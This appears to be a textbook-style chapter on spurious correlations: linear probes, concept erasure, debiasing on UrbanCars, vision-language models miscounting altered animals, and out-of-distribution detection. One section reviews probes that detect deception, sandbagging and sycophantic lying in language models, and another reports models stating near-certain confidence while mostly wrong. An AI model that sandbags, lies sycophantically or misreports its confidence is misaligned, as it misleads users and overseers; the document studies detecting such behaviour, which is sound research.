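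In the two-cue example, suppose pretraining gives shape a weight of 2.0 and background a weight of 0.5, so the classifier relies mainly on shape. Fine-tuning on the skewed sample moves these weights towards 2.20 and 2.94, so the classifier comes to rely more on background, even though the encoder started with good features.

*Averaging weights* goes part of the way back. If θ₀ holds the pretrained weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, the developer uses

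θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

With α = 0.5, the example gives 2.10 for shape and 1.72 for background, so shape again outweighs background, as it does for any α below about 0.67. However, tuning on held-out images with the same skew would lead to a larger α, just as it leads to too small a λ in IRM, so choosing α well requires some images that break the correlation. In a deep network, averaging the weights also differs from averaging the outputs, so the averaged network needs its own test.

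Fine-tuning can also damage features that are absent from the sample. Suppose an encoder outputs one number, w₁ × (duck cue) + w₂ × (albatross cue), with both weights equal to 1. A final layer multiplies this number by v, and a positive score means "waterbird". In the sample, the duck cue is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the albatross cue is always 0. If the new final layer happens to start at v = −2, training all three weights together by gradient descent in small steps, with a squared loss and targets of ±1, ends at v = −1.82 and w₁ = −0.55. Every training image gets the right score because the two negatives cancel. But the gradient for w₂ was always zero, so w₂ is still 1. An albatross with an albatross cue of +1 and a duck cue of 0 therefore scores −1.82, and the classifier calls it a landbird.

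*Training the last layer first* avoids this. With the encoder frozen, v moves to 1 and fits the sample exactly. When the developer then unfreezes the encoder, there is no error left to correct, so the encoder doesn't change and the albatross scores +1. With CLIP, the caption vectors of the classes are also a sensible starting point for the last layer.

This remedy protects the encoder's features but not how the last layer weights them. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that fitting only a last layer to ImageNet, on an unchanged CLIP encoder, significantly lowered effective robustness. A developer with a skewed sample would still need balanced images to fit the last layer, as in DFR.

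## Linear concept classifiers on frozen features

DFR keeps a trained encoder and fits a new linear layer to its features. The same recipe can test whether those features contain a particular concept, such as water, a wheel or an animal's number of legs. To fit such a *linear concept classifier*, or *probe*, a researcher

1. collects images that show the concept and images that don't,
2. passes them through the frozen encoder and records each image's feature vector z at one layer,
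3. fits weights v and an offset b, usually by logistic regression, so that v · z + b is positive for images with the concept and negative for the rest,
4. measures the rule's accuracy on held-out images.

The direction of v is the *concept activation vector*, or concept vector. Moving an image's features along it raises the probe's score. A simpler variant, the *pattern vector*, is the average feature vector of the images with the concept minus the average of the others.

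Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* that a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the concept, because a later layer can discard the information. An accurate probe may also have found something that usually accompanies the intended concept instead of the concept itself.

### How a correlated property enters the vector

Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers for each photograph of a bird, one for the bird's shape and one for the background. The shape number averages +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the background number averages +1 on water and −1 on land. Both vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The two classes are equally common, and 95% of the birds are on the matching background.

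Between waterbirds and landbirds, the average shape number differs by 2 and the average background number by 1.8. The pattern vector for "waterbird" is therefore (2, 1.8), which points 42 degrees away from the shape axis. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, its accuracy compares with that of a perfectly aligned vector as follows:

| Concept vector | Held-out images from the same source | Birds on the usual background | Birds on the unusual background |
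|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, (2, 1.8) | 90% | 92% | 53% |
| Shape only, (1, 0) | 84% | 84% | 84% |

As in the two-cue example, the rule that relies on the background has higher held-out accuracy, and more images from the same source would not change this.

### Testing whether probes match their concepts

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) examined how often this happens in a real network. They fitted probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, to a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. The layer outputs so many numbers per image that every probe separated its training images perfectly.

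They then ran each probe on more images without the object until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them, and trained a new probe to distinguish these mistakes from ordinary images without the object. Although none of its training images contained the object, the new probe detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The average cosine between the old and new vectors was 0.62, whereas the cosine between the vectors for two related concepts, sink and toilet, was 0.44.

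The experiment doesn't fully support Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' conclusion that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. A probe that responded only to the animal might still mistake mules for horses, and a new probe trained on the mules would then recognise horses quite well. The high cosine similarity between the two vectors is also partly due to how the 50 mistakes were selected, since they all score high on the first vector. The result does prove that high accuracy isn't enough to show that a vector represents the intended concept.

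In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the background of each test image with a random image that did not contain the object. They called accuracy on these images *hard accuracy*. They also computed a *segmentation score*, the share of the positive evidence for the object that comes from the region the object occupies.

| Way of fitting the vector | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
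|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Pattern vector | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 |
| Object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Logistic regression, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Object outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |
| Average of the two pooled vectors | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 |

"Object outlines" means that the researchers trained the vector to produce positive evidence only at positions inside the object. "Pooled" means that they first summed the features over all positions, so the probe could not weight the same feature differently at different positions. Without pooling, many probes for "building" responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

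Guessing would score 50%, so no method did well once the background was no longer a useful cue. Pooling improved hard accuracy without lowering ordinary accuracy, and a developer who has outlines of the objects can gain a little more. Part of the fall from 83% to 55% may come from the editing, which creates unnatural edges and lighting. The segmentation scores are harder to interpret because some objects fill only 1% of the picture, so a score of 0.16 can be well above what evenly spread evidence would give.

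The study's last measure, *augmentation robustness*, asks how far a harmless change to an image moves its features along the concept vector:

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

Here v has length 1 and Δz is the change in the features from flipping the image, turning it grey, adding noise or replacing the background. All the scores were above 0.9, which isn't reassuring because a random direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions would score about 0.992. Such a direction is almost at right angles to any given change. For new backgrounds, the unpooled logistic regression scored 0.938, so its vector was more sensitive to the background than a random one would be.

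The vectors capture more than the background. Moving an image's features along the "dog" vector raised the network's probability for a dog breed in about 70% of cases, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes. This difference disappeared at several late layers. Probe accuracy usually rises towards the end of a network, so choosing the layer with the highest accuracy can give a worse vector.

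More training data helped the logistic regression but not the pattern vector. If 99 of 100 positive images share a background, a single exception hardly changes their average, whereas logistic regression can shift its boundary to fit the exception.

### Removing a direction

If a concept vector can represent a shortcut, a developer might delete the shortcut from the features. For a vector u of length 1, the operation is

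z′ = z − (u · z) u

which sets the component along u to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. One deletion is seldom enough, because other directions may also carry traces of the background. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) therefore fits a new probe after each deletion and removes that probe's direction too, until no linear probe can predict the background. *Least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE) reaches the same end in one step, according to *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023), with a proof that no linear classifier can still predict the concept.

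Erasure can work very well when the unwanted property varies independently of the useful ones. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) removed information about language from the vectors of Swiss court summaries that describe the same cases in several languages. With one small encoder, searches between French and Italian then found the matching summary in the top ten results 54.5% of the time, up from 14.6%.

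A biased sample lacks this independence. In the bird example, a pattern vector for "water background" would be (1.8, 2), because most birds on water are waterbirds. Delzer and Bender describe this mixture of the confounding and causal concepts as a limit of pattern vectors fitted to correlated data. Deleting the direction (1.8, 2) leaves one number per image, and a rule based on that number is right about 92% of birds on the unusual background but only 53% on the usual one. If the researcher instead fits the vector to equal numbers of images from all four groups, it becomes (0, 2), and deleting it leaves the shape number unchanged.

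More thorough methods have the same problem. If the background matches the class in 95% of the sample, a linear rule that predicts the class perfectly also predicts the background with 95% accuracy. A method that stops every linear rule from predicting the background in that sample must therefore damage the class information. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several studies that found such losses, and proposes a way to limit them while still preventing any linear rule from predicting the background.

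### Two shortcuts in UrbanCars

Deletion becomes harder still when a sample has more than one shortcut. UrbanCars is a benchmark of urban and country cars in which each class usually appears with a matching background and object, such as a fire hydrant for urban cars or a cow for country cars. It was designed to expose a "whac-a-mole" problem, where suppressing one shortcut makes a classifier rely more on the other.

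*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) tested several removal methods on frozen CLIP features from this dataset. One of them, PRISM, uses a language model to list attributes that might be spurious, given only the class names. It then generates captions in which class and attribute vary independently, and learns a projection that makes captions indistinguishable if they differ only in the attribute. PRISM-mini involves no learning and simply projects out the attribute directions from CLIP's text encoder. The researchers also tested both methods with the two true shortcuts supplied.

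After each method, they fitted a linear classifier to the changed image features. The worst group consists of cars for which both the background and the object are unusual:

| Method | Worst group, attributes from a language model | Worst group, true attributes supplied |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 3.23% | 17.74% |
| PRISM-mini | 11.29% | 20.97% |

A plain linear classifier on the unchanged features scored 38.71% on the worst group. The removal methods also lowered overall accuracy, so they did not trade accuracy on common cases for accuracy on rare ones. The scores are multiples of 1/62, which suggests that the worst group has only 62 test images. If so, the plain classifier got 24 right and PRISM got 2, or 11 when given the true attributes, and these gaps are too large for sampling error to explain.

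The language model's wrong guesses explain part of the failure. It can suggest a country road for a country car, but general knowledge gives little hint of the second object, which was added to the pictures when the benchmark was made. Yet even with the right attributes, both methods scored below the plain classifier.

Mertia and colleagues think a likely reason is that the two shortcuts overlap. The cosine between the text directions for the background and the object was 0.58, so deleting the background direction leaves a remnant of the object direction with 81% of its original length (√(1 − 0.58²) = 0.81), which the classifier can use. For features that started as exactly the object direction, deleting that direction next puts back a component of −0.38 along the background direction.

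Overlap alone is an incomplete explanation. If the two directions were at right angles, deleting one would leave the other intact, which is worse than leaving part of it. Removing the plane that contains both directions deletes both shortcuts, however much they overlap. Mertia and colleagues also suggest that the projections remove information about the class, which fits the fall in overall accuracy. The two text directions shared a class component, which the researchers had to exclude before calculating the cosine.

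Refitting on the biased sample also seems to matter. In zero-shot classification, supplying the true attributes raised PRISM's worst-group accuracy to 30.65%, compared with zero for unchanged CLIP. This test didn't involve fitting a new classifier to the biased images, so the procedure didn't encourage use of the remaining traces of the shortcuts.

### Separating similar images of different classes

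Mertia and colleagues' own method starts from pairs of training images that belong to different classes but have very similar CLIP vectors, and it does not require anyone to name a shortcut. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of the 986 most similar cross-class pairs share a background or an object, compared with 18.1% of all 16 million cross-class pairs. If an urban car and a country car share a background, one of the two images must break the background correlation, so these pairs help find minority images without using group labels.

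The method learns a matrix W that transforms every feature vector. If s_ij is the cosine between images i and j after the transformation, the loss is

average over P of max(0, s_ij − m_push) + average over Q of max(0, m_pull − s_ij)

P holds the similar pairs from different classes, and Q holds dissimilar pairs from the same class. The first term pushes each pair in P apart until its cosine falls to m_push, and the second pulls each pair in Q together until its cosine reaches m_pull. The researchers then fit an ordinary linear classifier to the transformed features.

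Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose to 81.18%, averaged over three runs, and overall accuracy to 90.59%. In single runs, pushing alone gave 48.39%, pulling alone 6.45% and both together 83.87%.

This result needs independent confirmation. With 62 test images, the 95% interval around 81% is about ten points either way. The developer must also choose two similarity thresholds and two margins for each dataset, and how well those choices work depends on which exceptions the validation images contain. The paper also gives the plain classifier's overall accuracy as 81.18% in one place and 83.87% in another, although the worst-group figure is 38.71% in both.

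The gains were smaller elsewhere. On UrbanCars with DINOv3, an encoder trained without captions, worst-group accuracy rose from 80.65% to 83.87%, which would be a difference of two images. On Waterbirds it rose from 73.67% to 80.01%, whereas retraining the last layer on balanced images has reached about 90% with other encoders. The method also depends on training images that are exceptions to the correlation between class and shortcut. If the correlation were complete, no two images of different classes would share the shortcut, so the most similar pairs would provide no information about it.

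### Truth and deception probes in language models

Researchers also fit probes to language models' internal features to distinguish true statements from false ones, or honest answers from deceptive ones. They usually report AUROC, and a value below 0.5 means the probe ranks most positive-negative pairs in the wrong order.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception by Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the test datasets reached 0.869 to 0.950 using only the 100 directions in which the role-play features varied most, so the features contained enough information for all three tests.

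The source probe had therefore put its weight on the wrong directions. To find better ones, the researchers asked a language model to describe what each of the 100 directions distinguished and to rate how well that distinction would carry over to other settings. Restricting the probe to the 19 highest-rated directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Choosing directions with labelled test examples gave 0.929 and 0.832. These scores show how much a better choice could help, but someone facing an unknown kind of deception wouldn't have labelled examples of it. The results come from one model and one training dataset.

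Transfer depends strongly on how the datasets differ. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of statement, whose truth was a matter of definition, observation, logic, fiction or ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. They did little better than guessing on *sycophantic lying*, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They also failed on a dataset where the model had to pretend to be dishonest and a true statement counted as the lie. The labelling partly explains this second failure, because a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would rank every pair the wrong way round.

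A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. This shows that one direction can work for all of them, but not that it would detect a kind of lie absent from training. Ying and colleagues summarise earlier work with similar results, in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly.

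The angle between two probes almost fully explained how well one would work on the other's data, once the researchers counted only directions in which the data vary. For probe vectors w_A and w_B and the covariance matrix Σ of the test features, they calculated

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But it cannot replace a test on new data, because fitting w_B requires labels from the second dataset.

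Smaller fitting choices also affect transfer. Ying and colleagues compared layers, fitting methods and ways of combining the features of successive words. They got the best transfer between their truth datasets from logistic regression at a middle layer, trained on features averaged over the answer. Such comparisons can overstate how well a probe transfers if the final test is also used to choose the probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests probes trained on simple facts on ten deception datasets. One of its evaluations runs every probe on a dataset and reports the best result, which is an upper limit rather than an expected score.

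The largest improvement came from breaking correlations in the training data. In a test of earlier probes by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, language models answered factual questions either as an ordinary assistant or as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The instructions alone then reveal which answers are false. To remove this clue, the researchers placed the true and the false answer after the same character instructions. A further test pitted truth against obedience, by making the correct answer break a formatting instruction that the wrong answer followed. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B:

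| Training data of the probe | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict supplied information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
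| The same, with a further topic and orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data include questions the model was told to answer wrongly, so the true answer goes against the instruction and is less likely. The perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, since the training data break the correlation this column tests. The 0.976 is stronger evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

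Other correlated properties probably remain. von Klinski and colleagues also built tests that set truth against the likelihood of an answer and against a character's private beliefs. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on these two tests and on the obedience test. But it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instructions.

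## Counterfactual images and inputs outside every class

In Waterbirds images, a bird's shape can conflict with its background. Two properties of one object can also conflict, as in a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Neither "cat" nor "elephant" is plainly wrong, but a classifier's answer indicates whether it gives more weight to shape or to texture.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, made 1,280 *cue-conflict* images, each combining the shape of one picture with the texture of another. They defined *shape bias* as the share of answers that named the shape's class, out of all answers that named either the shape's class or the texture's class. It was 96% for people and 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The same architecture reached 81% when trained on copies of ImageNet with textures taken from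 randomly chosen paintings, so the preference for texture came largely from the training images.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the earlier finding of texture bias. They object to tests that force a choice between shape and texture, so they suppressed shape, texture or colour separately and measured how much accuracy fell. By this measure, convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 relied mostly on local shape, meaning small contours and parts rather than the whole outline.

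Both results can hold at once. If texture replaces the background in the two-cue example, the classifier follows texture in every conflict and has a shape bias of zero. But it is still right on 90% of images when texture is missing and on 95% when shape is missing, so it depends on the two cues almost equally. A conflict test shows which cue the classifier follows when the two disagree, even if that cue is only slightly stronger, which is useful for predicting how it will classify images such as cats with elephant skin. A suppression test measures how accurate the classifier is without one of the cues, which is more useful for blurred or colourless photographs.

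### Five-legged dogs and four-eared rabbits

A *vision-language model* joins an image encoder to a language model and answers questions about pictures. It has no fixed list of classes, but its training strongly biases it towards typical answers, such as four legs for a dog. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this bias overrides what a picture shows. They used an image generator to add one leg to 23 birds and 68 mammals, and kept only pictures in which a person could clearly see three or five legs. They then asked five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had.

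The models were right 2.12% of the time, and 94% of their answers gave the animal's usual number of legs. They had made no mistakes on a small set of unaltered pictures. GPT-5, added later, scored 4.8%. In another test, the five models saw the original and altered animals side by side and had to say whether both had the same number of legs. They answered "no" for only 12% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

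In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built a broader test from 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The alterations change the number of ears, wheels, wings and other parts on 379 kinds of subject, and each question offers four possible counts. Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the answer given was the usual count, so most of these errors were not random miscounts.

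Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, introduced PriVE-Bench, which adds missing object parts, changed logos, odd colours and brain scans. In the altered scans, the tumour region comes from a different type of MRI image than the surrounding tissue. Accuracy fell sharply on this benchmark too:

| Benchmark | Who answered | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
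| CounterCount | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| CounterCount | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| CounterCount | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| PriVE-Bench | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| PriVE-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| PriVE-Bench | Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the ordinary pictures in CounterCount, but the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%) did better on the altered ones. A high score on ordinary pictures is therefore poor evidence that a model counts, because recalling the usual number gives the same answer. Sonnet 5 and the other commercial model in the test, GPT-5.6 Luna, ran with reasoning switched off, so these scores are not the best they can do.

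The scores of 2% and 49.5% are not comparable enough to show a year of progress, because guessing among four options already scores 25% and many of CounterCount's alterations, such as a giraffe with five heads, are much more conspicuous than one extra leg. Results also depended on the kind of change. Models gave the usual count in about two-thirds of cases when a picture lacked an expected part, compared with 22% to 36% when it had extra parts. PriVE-Bench makes the task harder by including a reminder of what is usual before the question about the picture.

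### A probe that finds the fifth leg

A wrong answer could mean that the encoder failed to detect the extra leg, or that the language model failed to use that information. Vo and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, by fitting a linear probe to its encoder's features to tell five-legged mammals from four-legged ones. The probe was right on 95.26% of held-out pictures, while the full model scored 49.71%, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "four". A probe at the language model's last layer was still 89.08% accurate.

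The researchers conclude that the encoder detects the change and the language model overrides it. The commercial models that scored 2.12% are different systems, so the probe is at most indirect evidence about them. The probe may also have learned something other than the number of legs. If only the five-legged pictures went through an extra round of editing, traces of that editing would be perfectly correlated with the label. Testing the probe on a second set of four-legged pictures, edited without changing the legs, would show whether it relies on those traces.

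LLaVA-OneVision-S also counts poorly when prior knowledge does not suggest a wrong count. It scored only 65.52% at telling four plain rectangles from five, although a probe on its encoder reached 99.42%. Part of its failure with animals is therefore a general weakness in using information from its encoder.

A test with o4-mini suggests the same for a larger model. After it received two labelled examples and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, it gave the usual number 13% of the time, down from 97%. Its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, because most of its new answers were also wrong. GPT-4.1 reached 60.8% accuracy with the same help, so this weakness differs greatly between models.

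Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that expectations cause some of the errors, in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They located the parts of the image representation that identify the animal, and blocked the model from using them as it answered. On a mixture of ordinary and altered animals, Gemma-4-31B's counting accuracy rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking an equal number of randomly chosen parts helped less. Recognising the animal therefore seems to interfere with counting its legs.

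### Instructions, examples and closer views

If models have part of the information and fail to use it, a change to the input might be enough to help. The four studies tried several such changes. The gains below are in percentage points on altered images, and each row compares a model with itself:

| Change | Models | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | 4.3 | Alzahrani and colleagues |
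| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 | Alzahrani and colleagues |
| Reasoning before the answer | 4 | 3.8 | Alzahrani and colleagues |
| Cropped view of the altered part | GPT-5 | 4.5 | Sun and colleagues |
| Enlarged view of the altered part | Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.8 | Sun and colleagues |
| Removing the background | 5 | 21.1 | Vo and colleagues |
| 16 worked examples | Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.1 | Wang and colleagues |
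| 16 worked examples | Qwen3-VL-235B | 27.2 | Wang and colleagues |

The rows use different pictures and questions, so small differences between them mean little. Crops and enlargements were also less useful than they appear in the table. Sun and colleagues placed them around the part they knew had changed, which a user would have to find first. Even the better of the two views lowered the accuracy of five of the six open models.

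Worked examples gave the largest gain. Wang and colleagues put pictures with correct answers into the prompt before the question, half of them ordinary and half altered where possible. The tasks were counting legs, naming colours and shapes, and judging directions and positions. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose by 2.9 points for the 235-billion-parameter model and fell by 1.6 for the 32-billion one. Altered pictures benefited more, which suggests that the models learned more from the examples than the format of the answer. The examples helped smaller models much less.

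On leg counting, however, the examples had a cost. The 32-billion model gained 32.6 points on altered animals and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones. If a is the share of altered pictures, the examples raise overall accuracy only when

32.6a > 7.0(1 − a)

which requires a to be above about 18%. The larger model has almost the same break-even point. A user whose pictures nearly always show four-legged dogs would lose accuracy by adding such examples.

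The examples also brought no consistent improvement where counting itself is weak, as with 8 to 16 plain shapes and no animal to suggest an answer. This fits the result for o4-mini. A few examples can steer a model towards a skill it already has, but they don't teach it to count.

Models trained to mark the position of each object they count scored far higher on the altered animals than the much larger commercial models that Vo and colleagues tested. Moondream-2B, a small model that marks each object, scored 74.4%. Molmo-72B, which can mark positions but doesn't always, scored 90.1% on the questions where it did.

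### Ambiguous pictures and ambiguous questions

An image generator may draw an added leg badly, so that it looks like a tail, a shadow or a smear. A model that answers "four" might then be judging a bad picture reasonably. Sun and colleagues accept that such faults may affect their results. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on unaltered pictures, which indicates that some of their questions are difficult even without an alteration.

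People's answers limit how much of the fall this can explain. The 97.5% for people in CounterCount is less decisive than it looks, because it scores the majority vote of 25 people per picture. If each person independently had a 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Vo and colleagues scored individual answers from sixteen people who saw each picture for two seconds. Of their 80 answers on the altered animals, 93.75% were right and 5% gave the usual count. With so few answers, the true accuracy could be several points lower, but it could not plausibly approach the models' 2%. The high scores of the models that mark positions also show that most of the extra legs are visible and separate.

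These people had one advantage over models that received each picture separately. Half of the ten animals each person saw had an extra leg, so people could learn during the test to expect one. The models given worked examples had a comparable chance to learn, so they are the fairer comparison.

Even when the picture is clear, the question "How many legs does this animal have?" could be about the kind of animal, and a model might disregard a fifth leg as an error in the image. CounterCount removes this ambiguity with a warning that some pictures are altered and that the model should count only what it sees. With the warning, models' average accuracy rose from 49.5% to 53.8%, while people's rose from 97.5% to 97.8%. Misunderstanding the question therefore accounts for perhaps 4 of the 48 percentage points between models and people.

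### Pictures with no bird

A five-legged dog is still a dog, but some pictures belong to none of a classifier's classes. A Waterbirds classifier must call a photograph of an empty lake either "waterbird" or "landbird". Its last step turns the class scores z into probabilities,

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

and these always add up to one. Nothing is left over for "neither".

Developers can add a separate check that flags such inputs. The simplest, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, uses the highest class probability as a measure of confidence and rejects an image when it is low. Another common check measures how far an image's features z lie from the average features μ_c of the nearest class:

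d² = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance of the features within a class, so a deviation counts for less in directions where members of the class vary widely.

Both checks can fail when the encoder has learned a shortcut. One example is the encoder from the discussion of concept vectors, which outputs one number for shape and one for background, used with the same skewed sample of birds. This encoder gives a picture without a bird 0 for shape.

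| Picture | Shape | Background | Highest probability | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 98% | 0.01 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | −1 | 58% | 3.03 |
| Empty lake | 0 | 1 | 84% | 1.01 |
| Car against a plain wall | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.68 |

A confidence threshold of about 60% accepts 95% of birds. It rejects the car, but it also rejects the waterbird on land and accepts the lake. The distance check ranks the lake as more typical than the waterbird on land, and a threshold of about 6, which accepts 95% of birds, accepts all four pictures. The lake passes because it has the feature that the classifier relies on. If the background had been uncorrelated with the class in training, the lake's probability would have been 50%, and the confidence check would have rejected it.

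In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) measured this effect by comparing outsiders that carry the spurious feature, such as landscapes without birds, with outsiders that do not. The *false-positive rate*, the share of outsiders accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, was 74% for outsiders with the spurious feature and 37% for the others. Detection worsened as the correlation in the training sample became stronger.

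At those rates, a wildlife camera that took 900 photos of birds and 100 of empty landscapes would send on 74 of the landscapes as birds and discard 45 of the bird photos. If confidence follows the pattern in the table, a large share of the discarded photos would show birds against unusual backgrounds.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) questions whether better scores can solve the problem. It argues that a classifier trained only to separate its own classes may not learn the features that distinguish other images from them. For example, an aeroplane can resemble a cat in every feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. Uncertainty is also a poor measure of novelty, because a classifier can be unsure about an image from a class it knows and confident about one from outside its classes. The paper finds that larger models, more data and training on examples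 from outside the classes do not remove this mismatch.

The car in the table, for example, lies closer to the waterbirds than many waterbirds do, because neither of the encoder's numbers describes wheels or metal. An encoder with broader training might easily separate the car from the waterbirds. Adding a class such as "no bird" is a more direct remedy for inputs that a developer can foresee falling outside the existing classes. The new class needs examples over both water and land, or the classifier may learn another shortcut.

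### Deferring to a person

A classifier can also use its confidence score to *abstain*, leaving a doubtful image to a person. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and asking a person has a loss of c, the classifier minimises expected loss by abstaining whenever its highest probability is below 1 − c. With c = 0.1, it answers only when it is at least 90% confident. The rule depends on the probabilities being accurate for the images in use.

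In the two-cue example, the classifier is 99% confident when shape and background agree and 68% confident when they conflict. With the 90% threshold, it answers for 86% of images, and its accuracy rises from 95% on all images to 99.4% on those it answers. For birds on a misleading background, however, accuracy on answered images stays at zero. The classifier abstains on 90% of these birds and gets the rest wrong, because it answers only when the shape is misleading too.

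*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found this pattern in real networks. Abstention raised average accuracy on five image and text datasets but could widen the gaps between groups, especially where spurious correlations were present. Whether this does harm depends on what happens to the deferred images. A survey that drops them loses most of its waterbirds on land, but if a person checks each one, 90% of the birds on misleading backgrounds get a careful answer.

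Asking a vision-language model how confident it is is an easy but unreliable substitute for these probabilities. Vo and colleagues asked two models for their confidence on all seven of their tasks, which also included altered logos, flags and chessboards. Claude Sonnet 3.7's stated confidence averaged 98%, but its accuracy was 16%. For o4-mini the figures were 85% and 20%. Repeating the questions would not have exposed the errors either, because across five runs the models gave their most frequent answer 93% of the time. No confidence threshold would have separated the right answers from the wrong ones without rejecting nearly every answer.

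### Concepts that people have not settled

An empty lake contains no waterbird under any definition of the word. Other inputs are difficult because people have never decided whether the concept covers them. Vo and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for including one such case, a picture of a horse with humps paired with the question of which animal stores fat in its humps. A horse with humps is arguably no longer a horse, so neither "horse" nor "camel" is clearly wrong. Vo and colleagues used only counting questions, partly to avoid such disputes.

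"Waterbird" also has unsettled cases. The Hawaiian goose is a waterbird by ancestry, since it belongs to the waterfowl, but a landbird by habitat, since it lives mostly on dry ground, including old lava flows. The Waterbirds dataset assigns each of its species to a class, so building it never required a general choice between the two meanings.

Armstrong argued in 2026 that standard classifiers do not detect inputs that fall outside their categories. In his account, a person first senses that a situation doesn't fit, then works out which properties matter, then weighs them to reach a verdict. A standard classifier skips the first two steps and applies its existing categories to every input. For example, it will distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the images until someone retrains it.

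The claim is too strong if taken literally. At the false-positive rates that Ming and colleagues reported, a separate check caught 63% of inputs outside every class when they lacked the spurious feature, but only 26% when they had it. A classifier without such a check does not flag these inputs. The claim is therefore close to right for inputs that resemble the training data in the features the classifier uses.

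The usual reply is that wider training data will suffice, because systems keep getting better at describing scenes and cases that are strange today will be in the next training sample. Armstrong answers that each round of new data leaves new cases outside it, though he concedes that both sides can cite the record as support. Some evidence supports the usual reply for rare but settled concepts, since CLIP's accuracy rises with the number of examples, though slowly.

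For unsettled concepts, more data cannot supply the missing decision. If a share q of annotators call the Hawaiian goose a waterbird, the expected training loss for a predicted probability p is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = q. With q = 0.6, a perfectly trained classifier outputs 60%, and further labels only make that figure more exact. A blurred photograph of a mallard might also get 60%. The two need different treatment, because a sharper photograph would resolve the mallard and leave the goose exactly where it was.

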